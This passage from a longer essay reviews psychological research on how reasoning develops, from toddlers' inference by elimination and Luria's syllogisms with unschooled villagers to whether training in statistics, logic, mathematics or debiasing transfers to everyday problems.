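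These results still conflict with the failures at 15 months, possibly because searching for a toy demands more of an infant than watching a scene. An infant who searches has to remember which place is empty and keep herself from going there. If this explanation is right, infants can make the inference before they can act on it, but nobody has shown this directly.

### Cups and stickers

Success in finding a toy is not always evidence of logic either. In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016), an experimenter hid a ball in one of two buckets and showed 24 toddlers, all about 23 months old, that one bucket was empty. The toddlers went to the other bucket in 78.5 per cent of trials. They may have inferred that the ball had to be there. But they may still have thought only that it might be there, or they may have avoided the empty bucket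 without having any opinion about the other.

A harder game with four cups separates inference from these alternatives. An experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, and then the child learns that A is empty. Cup B must now contain a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who makes this inference should choose B, while one who only avoids the empty cup should choose B about a third of the time. Ninety-six children played, 24 in each age group. Children aged three and over chose B well above chance, but those aged two and a half chose it only 36 per cent of the time.

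Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2020), in *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?*, repeated the game with 100 children and a puppet called Sally the Snake, and even the youngest group passed. They also added a version in which Sally took a sticker out of A. Since each pair of cups had only one sticker, B was now empty, and the child should choose C or D. A child guessing among the three remaining cups would choose C or D two times in three.

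| Age | A empty, 2016 | A empty, 2020 | Sticker taken from A, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| 3 | 58% | 76% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Only the five-year-olds passed both versions. Gautam and colleagues suggest that younger children understand the situation as "A or B, and maybe both", in which case B might still contain a sticker after Sally has taken one from A. They also suggest that children may learn to infer that something is present before they learn to infer that something is absent.

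Jones and Call summarise a different explanation for the youngest children's trouble, from the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey. They think a young child imagines one place where the sticker could be and then treats that guess as a fact. She would see no difference between a cup that must contain a sticker and one she has guessed contains it. Mody and Carey's practice rounds offered one cup that certainly held a sticker and a pair of cups with a sticker in one of them. Such a child should choose the certain cup about half the time, and the two-and-a-half-year-olds did so 47 per cent of the time.

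Even so, most later studies have found the inference in children of two and three. Grigoroglou, Chan and Ganea found that two-and-a-half-year-olds passed the four-cup game when an adult told them that a cup was empty. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) tested 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years. The toddlers eliminated alternatives when learning new words, learning facts about a person and working out who had won a race, which suggests a general method. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 children reliably chose a gumball machine that had to produce the right gumball over one that only might.

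Children seem to reason by elimination before they understand the word "or". *Logical thought and logical words* (2026) reports that 24 three-year-olds identified a hidden object by elimination in 88 per cent of trials that used only pictures. They then heard sentences such as "The object is the car or the ball" and saw evidence that ruled out one of the two objects. Another 24 children heard the same sentences after a practice game that needed no inference. Children who had practised elimination named one of the two objects in the sentence 89 per cent of the time, and the others 75 per cent, which was not reliably above chance. So a few minutes of reasoning without words helped children understand "or".

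These children had not been taught in school, but they had heard people talk for two or three years, and in Mody and Carey's practice rounds an adult explained her choices aloud. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against schooling as the source of the inference than against ordinary upbringing.

### Luria and the white bears

A child who works out which cup has the sticker is reasoning about things in front of her. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria wanted to know whether adults without schooling could reason from statements about things they had never seen. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes the plan as the first far-reaching study of intellectual functions among adults in a non-literate traditional society. He also hoped to watch people's thinking change as their society rapidly changed.

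In 1931 and 1932 Luria took his team to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was setting up collective farms and schools. They talked to peasants who could not read, and to others who had taken short courses or studied for a few years. Luria's *Cognitive Development: Its Cultural and Social Foundations* (1974) reports many of these conversations. In the best-known problem, the interviewer said that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are.

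A 37-year-old villager who could not read answered that he didn't know, because he had seen a black bear and no others. When the interviewer pressed him to answer from the words he had been given, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." He was willing to believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but he couldn't say himself because he had never seen one. He was then told that cotton needs heat and that England is cold, and asked whether cotton would grow there. He said that he had never been beyond his own region. Unschooled people did much better with problems about familiar things, and people with even a little education usually solved both kinds.

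Luria also asked people to repeat the problems. In one, precious metals don't rust, gold is a precious metal, and the question is whether gold rusts. Schooled people repeated it easily. Some unschooled people turned it into two separate questions or said that precious metals do rust. Luria concluded that they had not heard the sentences as a single argument, and that reasoning from words alone develops with schooling and new kinds of work.

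Luria's comparison can't show that schooling caused the difference in reasoning. The villagers with some education were often young people active on the new collective farms, who may have differed from their neighbours beforehand. The researchers were also educated strangers who arrived while the state was forcing peasants onto these farms, so villagers may have had good reasons not to vouch for anything they hadn't seen.

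### Could they not reason, or would they not play?

The villager who refused to talk about the bears reasoned correctly from his own rule, which was to make claims only about things he had seen or heard of from someone reliable. He would not take the interviewer's first sentence as given.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, American psychologists who worked in Liberia, got the same kind of answer. Scribner told a Kpelle farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. The farmer replied that he could answer if he knew the man, but he didn't know him, so he couldn't. His reply is itself an argument from a conditional, and it is valid if we read his "if" as "only if", which is what "if" means in the mother's promise about mowing the lawn.

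Scribner sorted people's explanations into those that relied on the premises and those that relied on what the speaker knew of the world. People who relied on the premises nearly always reached the right conclusion, whether or not they had been to school, but unschooled people relied on them less often. Scribner and Cole later studied the Vai, another Liberian people, many of whom learn to read their own script at home. Going to school changed how people handled logical problems, but learning the script made little difference. This suggests that schools teach something besides reading, probably the habit of reasoning from the premises given, even when the question seems odd.

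Luria concluded that people were acquiring new ways of thinking. Cole (1976), who edited the English translation of Luria's book, disagreed in *Foreword*. He was inclined to see them as applying ways of thinking they already had to the kind of conversation the experiment required.

An experiment can help decide between Luria and Cole. If unschooled adults can't make the inference, introducing the question differently shouldn't help them, but if they are declining to accept a stranger's premises, they should do better when nobody expects the premises to match their experience. The psychologists Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested this in Brazil by giving adults with little or no schooling problems with unfamiliar premises (*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, 2005). The adults were much more likely to reason from the premises, and to justify their answers by them, when the problems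 were set on a distant planet. Dias and Harris had earlier found a similar effect in children aged four to six. Told that all cats bark and that Rex is a cat, children are more likely to conclude that Rex barks if the story is make-believe.

This is strong evidence for Cole's side of the dispute. Mentioning another planet can't teach anyone logic, so the people must already have been able to draw the conclusion. It also fits with Mercier's finding that discussion improved the answers of K'iche' Maya villagers with little schooling. Luria may still have been right that something was missing, though much less than he thought. People who can't repeat a problem as a connected argument will have trouble with a long one, however willing they are to play along, and keeping unfamiliar sentences in mind as a unit presumably takes practice.

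### Growing up without a language

All these adults grew up among people who talked to them. To find out how reasoning depends on an ordinary upbringing, we would have to study people who missed some of it.

Cases of extreme childhood neglect are weak evidence about what reasoning appears without schooling. Genie, whom the authorities in Los Angeles found in 1970 at the age of thirteen, had spent most of her childhood tied up in a room, and she never learned normal grammar. Her father had denied her speech, movement, affection and decent food, so nobody can tell which loss did the damage. He also believed that she was disabled from infancy, so it is unclear what she would have been like otherwise. The same doubt applies to Peter, the boy whom Swift met in London. The historian Lucy Worsley and a geneticist she consulted have suggested, based on his portrait, that he had a rare genetic condition,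 in which case his story shows nothing about upbringing.

Deaf children of hearing parents are better evidence. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that they usually have no other developmental problems but often learn a full language years late because nobody around them signs. Their families can still feed them, love them and include them in daily life.

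Research on deaf children who learn language late has concentrated on how they reason about other people's beliefs. In the usual test, a girl called Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the ball to a box. Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the ball was moved. Most hearing children can predict this by about age five. The late learners take longer to reach this point, even when the test uses almost no words, and those with better vocabulary and grammar tend to do better.

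Before the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language. When special schools brought deaf children together, the children began to create one, and younger children who arrived later made it richer. The first group therefore grew up with a simpler language than the next.

In a 2009 study, the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave older and younger signers a false-belief test with pictures that needed very little language. The older signers did worse, although they were adults with many more years of social experience. They also used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Over the next two years some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false belief improved too. Pyers and Senghas concluded that language drives this development and that social experience alone is not enough.

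*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* compared Nicaraguan signers with deaf adults who had only gestures invented at home, and with hearing Spanish speakers who had never been to school. The conclusion in its title is plausible, but the groups were small and the tests measure more than language. Only 4 of the 8 Spanish speakers passed one task and 3 passed another, although they had heard Spanish since birth. The rest surely know that people can be mistaken. They may have found the question strange, as Luria's peasants did, and some of the signers' failures may have the same cause.

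The form of the test matters for deaf children too. In *False belief understanding in deaf children*, Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) gave false-belief tests to children aged four to eight who had some hearing through cochlear implants. The children did better than chance when the story was told in words, but not in two versions without words. One of those versions relies on looking times, and hearing infants typically pass it by about age two. Perhaps language gives these deaf children another way to reach the answer, while hearing children pick up something earlier from conversation. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on more complicated false-belief tests, but the questions were written, so the study may have measured their reading.

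Reasoning about beliefs is only one kind of reasoning, so the late learners' difficulty with it doesn't show that people without language don't reason at all. Many of them probably eliminate alternatives as well as anyone, since toddlers do it before they understand "or". They seem to find it harder to understand that someone else is acting for a mistaken reason. That skill is especially useful for arguing, because to change a person's mind we usually need to know what he wrongly believes. McDowell's claim that children enter the practice of giving reasons through language fits this evidence better than it fits the studies of infants.

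Reasoning by elimination and a rough sense of likelihood therefore develop without lessons, as walking does. Understanding that people can hold false beliefs is more like a first language, because it depends on having people to talk with. Willingness to reason from a stranger's premises is closer to literacy, because in everyday life it comes mostly from schooling. But it is a much smaller step than learning to read, if being asked to imagine another planet is enough to bring it out.

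## What teaching and practice change

Locke hoped that geometry would teach people to reason about everything else, and Aristotle thought that teaching and habit complete our reason. Neither compared pupils with similar people who had no teaching. Psychologists have made many such comparisons, for lessons as short as 25 minutes and courses as long as two years. They have looked especially for *transfer*, the use of something learned on one kind of problem to solve a different kind.

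Formal discipline is the idea that studying an abstract subject trains the mind in general, and educators took it for granted for most of Western history. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces it from Plato, who wanted the leading men of his state to learn arithmetic, to the schools that made boys learn Latin and Greek. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett quotes an English teacher who thought the one great merit of Latin was "its tremendous difficulty".

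At the start of the twentieth century the American psychologist Edward Thorndike turned his profession against this idea. In his experiments, for example, practice at estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape did little to help people estimate the areas of others. He concluded that training the mind means developing thousands of separate capacities. If he was right, people do not become rational in general, through geometry or anything else, but only better at particular things.

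### A rule about samples

A large random sample is likely to resemble the whole more closely than a small one, a rule known as the law of large numbers. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether people who learned this rule would apply it outside statistics.

One of their problems was about baseball batting averages, the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit. Two weeks into the season, the best average in the major leagues is usually about .450, but nobody has ever finished a season with an average that high. Chance affects an average more after two weeks of attempts than after a full season, so the early leader's average would probably fall even if he didn't crack under pressure and pitchers took no more care against him.

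Suppose there are 100 good hitters, each with a 30 per cent chance of a hit on every attempt. After 40 attempts each of them should have about 12 hits. An average of .450 takes 18, and

P(18 or more hits in 40) ≈ 0.03,

so about three of the hundred will have reached .450 by luck alone. Over a season of 500 attempts, a hitter would need 225 hits when he can expect 150, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. The leader's average will therefore fall even if nothing about him or the pitchers changes.

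The first experiment had 347 participants, both adults and high school students from New Jersey. Some read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. Others read three everyday problems with worked answers. A third group did both, which took about 25 minutes. Everyone then answered everyday problems in their own words, including 15 that called for the rule.

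| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One sentence stating the rule, with an example | 44% | 58% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Sampling and the urn | 56% | 67% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, tested transfer more directly. One group studied worked examples about obvious games of chance, another about things people can measure, such as sports results, and a third about matters of taste, such as which college to choose. All three groups did much better than untrained students. Contrary to what Thorndike would have expected, none did especially well on the kind of problem it had studied.

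Fong and colleagues caution that their three kinds of problem were very broad, so narrower ones might have shown less transfer. They also note that the test came straight after the lesson, when the rule was still fresh.

### Teaching or reminding

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests sides of four feet, which would make the area four times as large, and then three feet, which is also wrong. After more questions, he agrees that the new square must stand on the diagonal of the old one. Socrates takes this to show that the boy had the knowledge all along. Fong and colleagues mention the scene because it raises a problem for their own work, since 25 minutes of training with an urn may only have reminded people of something they already knew.

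Training seems to do more than remind people of the rule. The group that read one sentence about the rule, which should have been enough of a reminder, did no better than the group that read nothing. Training also made answers better, as well as more often statistical, which a reminder alone shouldn't do.

These answers show that people learned something, but not that they started from nothing. Fong and colleagues think people already have a rough, intuitive version of the rule, which they pick up from repeatedly seeing that large samples are more reliable, and that a short lesson sharpens it. This is probably the best explanation of why so short a lesson worked. Anybody can memorize a telephone number in a minute, but applying a new rule to cases the teacher never mentioned takes some understanding of what the rule is for.

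The last experiment tested students outside their course. Fong and colleagues picked 193 male students at random from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and telephoned half of them in the first week of term and half in the last. The interviewer said she was running a survey of opinions about sport. Among other things, she asked why the baseball player who wins the Rookie of the Year award usually does worse in his second season. Of the students called in the first week, 16 per cent gave a statistical explanation, such as that the winner had had an exceptional year, compared with 37 per cent of those called in the last. On a question about batting averages, the share rose from 50 to 70 per cent. On two other questions the course made no difference.

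Because the students were split into halves at random, the gain can't come from abler students choosing statistics, though a term of other courses may have contributed. Students used the rule on the telephone at home, when nobody had hinted that it was relevant. But after a whole term of statistics, 63 per cent still didn't think of chance when they heard about the Rookie of the Year.

The first experiment showed the same pattern. Participants used statistical reasoning on 75 per cent of the problems about games of chance but only 33 per cent of those about matters of taste. When they did use it, they used it about equally well on both. People seem to have more trouble noticing that a rule applies than applying it.

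Fong and colleagues left out the hardest problems, such as Linda, and suggest that a short lesson may help only where some untrained people already succeed. Even several advanced courses in statistics did not protect the Stanford doctoral students from the error when the two statements about Linda were in a list of eight. A lesson aimed at that particular error does better. Truong (2022) repeated and extended a 1989 experiment by Franca Agnoli and David Krantz that used Venn diagrams to train people to resist the tempting answer. In such a diagram, feminist bank tellers are the overlap between two circles, which shows that there can't be more of them than bank tellers. The training carried over to new problems, even when Truong disguised its purpose.

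### Why lessons in logic did little

In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tried to teach people the logic that Wason's four-card task requires. Participants had 40 hours of instruction covering "if" statements, including which inferences from them are valid. They did no better than before on four versions of the task.

A brief lesson on obligations worked much better. It covered rules that require one thing whenever another happens, and how to check whether somebody has broken them. In one such problem, described by Lehman and colleagues, a health official at Manila airport must make sure that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. The official has to turn over the form that says "entering" and the form that lists only other inoculations. This problem has the same logical structure as the four-card task, but most people find it easy.

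A grant summary on Grantome reports that lessons in practical rules of this sort helped people immediately and a week or two later, while lessons in formal rules didn't help even immediately. Nisbett attributes the difference to how "gracefully" a new rule fits with the rules people already have. Everyone has some idea of what permission is, and of why one bad meal doesn't prove that a restaurant is bad, so a teacher can build on those ideas. People have no similar idea for a teacher to build on when explaining the less obvious implications of "if". Nisbett thinks everyone learns some other logical rules just by living in the world, such as the rule that if it's A or B and not A, it must be B. The way two- and three-year-olds look for stickers supports his view.

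Some psychologists doubt that the four-card task measures reasoning about "if". If they are right, the failure of the logic lessons is weaker evidence than it seems. Nisbett also reports that two years of graduate study in philosophy did not improve students' reasoning about "if" but did help them with some other logical forms and with finding damaging objections to a claim. Finding such objections is closer to what most people mean by reasoning well.

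### Two years of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues studied the effects of a longer education by giving a reasoning test to first- and third-year graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at Michigan, then retesting students from the first-year group two years later.

In one question, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12 per cent since an unpopular police chief took office. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18 per cent over the same period in the two nearest cities of similar size. To see this, a student has to realise that the mayor's figure means little without a comparison.

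On questions about statistics and method, psychology students improved the most over the two years and medical students also improved substantially, while law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. On problems about the logic of "if", psychology, medical and law students all improved, but chemistry students again did not. Familiarity with the test doesn't explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, six weeks apart, scored no higher the second time.

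These differences match what the students practised in their courses. Psychology students regularly deal with control groups and samples of people. Medical students learn that tests give false positives and that smokers also tend to drink coffee. Law students work with permissions and obligations. Chemistry students mostly study causes that always produce their effects, so they had little occasion to practise these kinds of reasoning.

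Lehman and colleagues repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, comparing first-year and third-year students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for the students' scores on the graduate entrance examination.

| | Year | Psychology, social branches | Psychology, natural-science branches | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and method | First | 41% | 47% | 29% |
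| | Third | 64% | 36% | 34% |
| Logic of "if" | First | 33% | 53% | 39% |
| | Third | 52% | 36% | 31% |

Social psychologists and their near colleagues gained 24 points in statistics and method, which agrees with the Michigan results. Their 19-point gain in logic is less certain, because psychologists in the natural-science branches lost 17 points on the same questions, and studying the brain is unlikely to make people worse at logic. Each year included only eight or nine psychologists from the natural-science branches and 15 to 17 from the social branches, so chance could produce large swings in either direction.

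Students also choose their own subjects. Those who completed the Michigan study began with similar scores on statistics and logic whatever their subject, but people who choose psychology may be readier to learn about control groups than people who choose chemistry. Even so, the results support neither Locke nor Thorndike completely. Study changed how people thought about police chiefs and baseball players, which they had not been studying, but it improved only the kinds of reasoning they used all the time in their subject.

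### A year of mathematics

Locke recommended mathematics as training in reasoning. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed English pupils through the first year of their A-levels, the optional courses taken from about 16 to 18. They tested 44 pupils who had chosen mathematics and 38 who had chosen English literature without mathematics, at the start and end of the year. The mathematics course did not teach logic, and only one of the 929 examination questions set between 2009 and 2011 contained an explicit "if… then" sentence.

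The test had 32 items, each asking whether a conclusion follows. Suppose the rule is "If the card has a T, then it has a 7." The table shows the four possible conclusions, how many people usually accept each, and how much the mathematics pupils changed during the year, in standard deviations.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Usually accepted by | Change after a year of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a T, so it has a 7 | Yes | about 100% | +0.41 |
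| It has no T, so it has no 7 | No | 55% | −0.61 |
| It has a 7, so it has a T | No | 75% | −0.47 |
| It has no 7, so it has no T | Yes | 60% | −0.45 |

The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four inferences. The mathematics pupils got better at the first three and worse at the last, which is a valid inference. They seem to have started treating the rule as irrelevant to any card without a T.

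Attridge and Inglis suspect that this comes from solving equations. To solve x² + 8x + 19 = 0, a pupil can rewrite it as (x + 4)² + 3 = 0. A square is never negative, so the left side is at least 3 and the equation has no real solution. Every step goes forward, from an assumption to what follows from it. The last inference in the table is easiest to reach backwards, by supposing that the card does have a T and finding a contradiction. Pupils don't regularly argue like that until they meet more advanced proofs.

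Locke was therefore partly right. A year of mathematics changed how pupils handled non-mathematical arguments, and differences in intelligence or earlier exam results did not account for it. But the arguments were about letters and numbers on cards, not religion or politics, where Locke most wanted improvement. A person who reasons like these pupils would probably turn over only the A in Wason's task, which is a common mistake. And since the pupils had chosen mathematics, the result might not hold if everybody had to study it.

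### Lessons about particular biases

Other researchers teach people about the errors themselves. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues gave people a single session with either a computer game or a video about three biases, then tested them immediately and again at least two months later. The game let players make the errors, get feedback and practise avoiding them.

In a first experiment, a training video reduced three biases by about 19 per cent immediately and 20 per cent in the long run, and a training game did better (Medical Xpress, 2016). A second experiment tested anchoring, judging by resemblance, and the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. The game reduced these biases by about 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent later, and the video by about 25 and 19 per cent. The gains extended to contexts and types of question that the training hadn't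 covered. Even so, people who played the game in the second experiment later still had about three-quarters of their original bias.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge then tested whether such training affects decisions that people don't know are being tested. Business students played a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. In a course exercise, they also decided whether a racing team should enter a race. Some did the exercise before the training and others after it, and nobody connected it with the game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose to race, the option that fitted the first impression the case gave. The effect was as strong 43 days or more after the training as it was about 11 days after.

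Better students might have signed up for earlier sessions, but the effect also appeared in a comparison of only those students who trained one day before the exercise and those who trained one day after it. It remained when the analysis allowed for grades, entrance scores and work experience.

Not racing was the cautious choice as well as the right one, and trained students were less confident than the others, so the game may only have made them warier. Their written reasons suggest that it did more, because they gave fewer arguments for racing. But a case in which the bold choice was correct would test this better. PsyPost notes that the finding comes from a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it in other settings.

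Training can also be much shorter. In *From Bias to Sound Intuiting* (2021), Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem to people who had got it wrong, then tested them on new problems of the same form using De Neys's two-answer method. After the explanation, most participants got even their first, hurried answer right, and the effect lasted at least two months.

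That people can solve the bat-and-ball problem after being taught the rule counts against the view that many are unable to solve it. It also shows that a newly learned rule can quickly start to work like an intuition. But these people have learned to recognise only one kind of puzzle, which is little help in making decisions about a pension.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials of bias training for students, with 10,941 participants. The reviewers say in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that even successful training had modest effects. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) adds that training on a range of biases helped most.

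According to EducationHQ, the educational psychologist John Sweller thinks that people reason well about a subject only because they know a lot about it, and that no method of instruction can teach critical thinking as such. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, disagrees. The trials count against Sweller's strongest claim, because the students in them did learn something general. But the small effects suggest that much of good thinking does depend on knowing the subject. A person who knows nothing about medicine can't evaluate a diagnosis just by remembering to consider the alternatives.

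### Practice that tells people when they are wrong

People practise judging every day but don't seem to improve much. University of Queensland researchers point out that we tend to remember only the times we were right. A reader who never notices that average word length varies more between lines than between pages has had plenty of practice, but nobody has told him he was wrong. Aristotle likewise observed that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones.

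The Good Judgment Project gave people a better kind of practice. From 2011 to 2015 it entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, with questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities and got a score when the answer became known. In its simplest form, the score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event happened, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36.

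The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module in probability, which took less than an hour and covered topics such as base rates. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over the untrained group in each of the four years. Practice and cognitive ability also helped, and the three effects were largely independent.

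The evidence from forecasting training is unusually good because the questions were about real events, covered many subjects and arose months after the lesson. But the training had only modest effects, and the participants were volunteers who were already interested in forecasting. Practice helped independently of the training, so a lesson doesn't replace it. However, people weren't randomly assigned to forecast more or less, so those who forecast more may already have been better at it.

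### What schools can do

Some of the largest gains come from schools where pupils start with little. In the Informed Health Choices project, researchers taught children in Uganda to question claims about medical treatments, such as the claim that a remedy must work because people have used it for a long time. Allen Nsangi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned half of 120 primary schools to receive a textbook and nine 80-minute lessons. More than 10,000 children took a test at the end of the term, and 69 per cent of those who had received the lessons passed, compared with 27 per cent of the others. A year later, the figures were about 80 and 52 per cent.

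The researchers wrote the test to match the lessons, so it measures whether children learned what they were taught, not whether they reason better in general. Still, these children were about ten to twelve, often in crowded classrooms, and they learned principles that many educated adults don't use. That would be hard to explain if they had lacked the ability to weigh evidence.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, taught about 1,700 Spanish high school students to avoid seeing causes where there are none, as people do when they credit a pill for curing a cold that would have gone away anyway. The students learned to ask what happens without the pill. Their improvement was medium to large and was still present six months later.

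Lessons in critical thinking have also produced gains on more general tests. Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined 341 results and found an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring helped. But what counts as good thinking varies between subjects, as the American Federation of Teachers' *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* points out. It gives the example of college students who learned in psychology to tell an experiment from a correlation, a useful skill but one that historians can seldom use.

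Ordinary schooling seems to raise general ability too. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They found that each extra year of education added between about one and five IQ points. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Studies that adjusted for people's earlier scores gave the smallest estimates. Studies of countries that had raised the school-leaving age gave larger ones. Some people there stayed in school only because the law changed, so their intelligence can't explain their extra schooling.

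Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's result means that scores on intelligence tests, which Stanovich uses to measure processing power, partly reflect education. It doesn't show how much of the gain in scores comes from learning particular skills that the tests require. But because education affects the scores, a correlation between reasoning and intelligence doesn't show that good reasoning is inborn.

### Can people learn to want to think?

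On Aristotle's view, knowing a rule is not enough. A person who reasons well only when an examiner asks is like a pupil who writes correctly only because somebody tells him what to write. The closest tests of this distinction are those in which people don't know they are being tested, such as the telephone survey and the racing case.

Nisbett describes how a short lesson can change the way people reason about money they have already spent. Many people who have bought tickets for a basketball game feel they must go, even if the star player isn't playing and it has begun to snow. Economists say the money is gone either way, so you should go only if you would still want to had the tickets been free. Students learned this rule in less than an hour. Two weeks later, researchers telephoned them, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked quite different from those in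 the lesson. The trained students followed the rule more often than untrained ones.

A complete university course in economics had no such effect, though a lesson of under an hour did, perhaps because the lesson was about everyday choices and the course was mostly about markets. Economics professors, who have spent years with the rule, do use it more than biologists or humanities professors, both in thinking about public policy and in deciding whether to walk out of a bad film. Nisbett also reports that people who use such rules earn more and get better grades, even allowing for their entrance scores. But conscientious students may both get better grades and choose more carefully, so this is weak evidence that the rule itself helps.

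These results suggest that people can acquire the habit of using a particular rule. It is less clear that anyone has trained the broader dispositions Stanovich has in mind, such as enjoying thinking or looking for evidence against one's own side. Attridge and Inglis found that a year of mathematics made no difference to how much pupils said they liked thinking. Scores on Frederick's test of reflection rose slightly over the year, but about as much for the literature pupils.

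Aristotle would not have expected much from a year of lessons, let alone an hour. No experiment has randomly assigned children to the long upbringing he had in mind. The closest comparison here is graduate school, where students spend years among people who expect them to ask about control groups and notice when they don't. Those students did learn to ask about control groups when judging a claim about a police chief. But they were adults who had chosen this training, and they had not voted for the chief, so the result doesn't show whether they would ask the same question about someone they supported.
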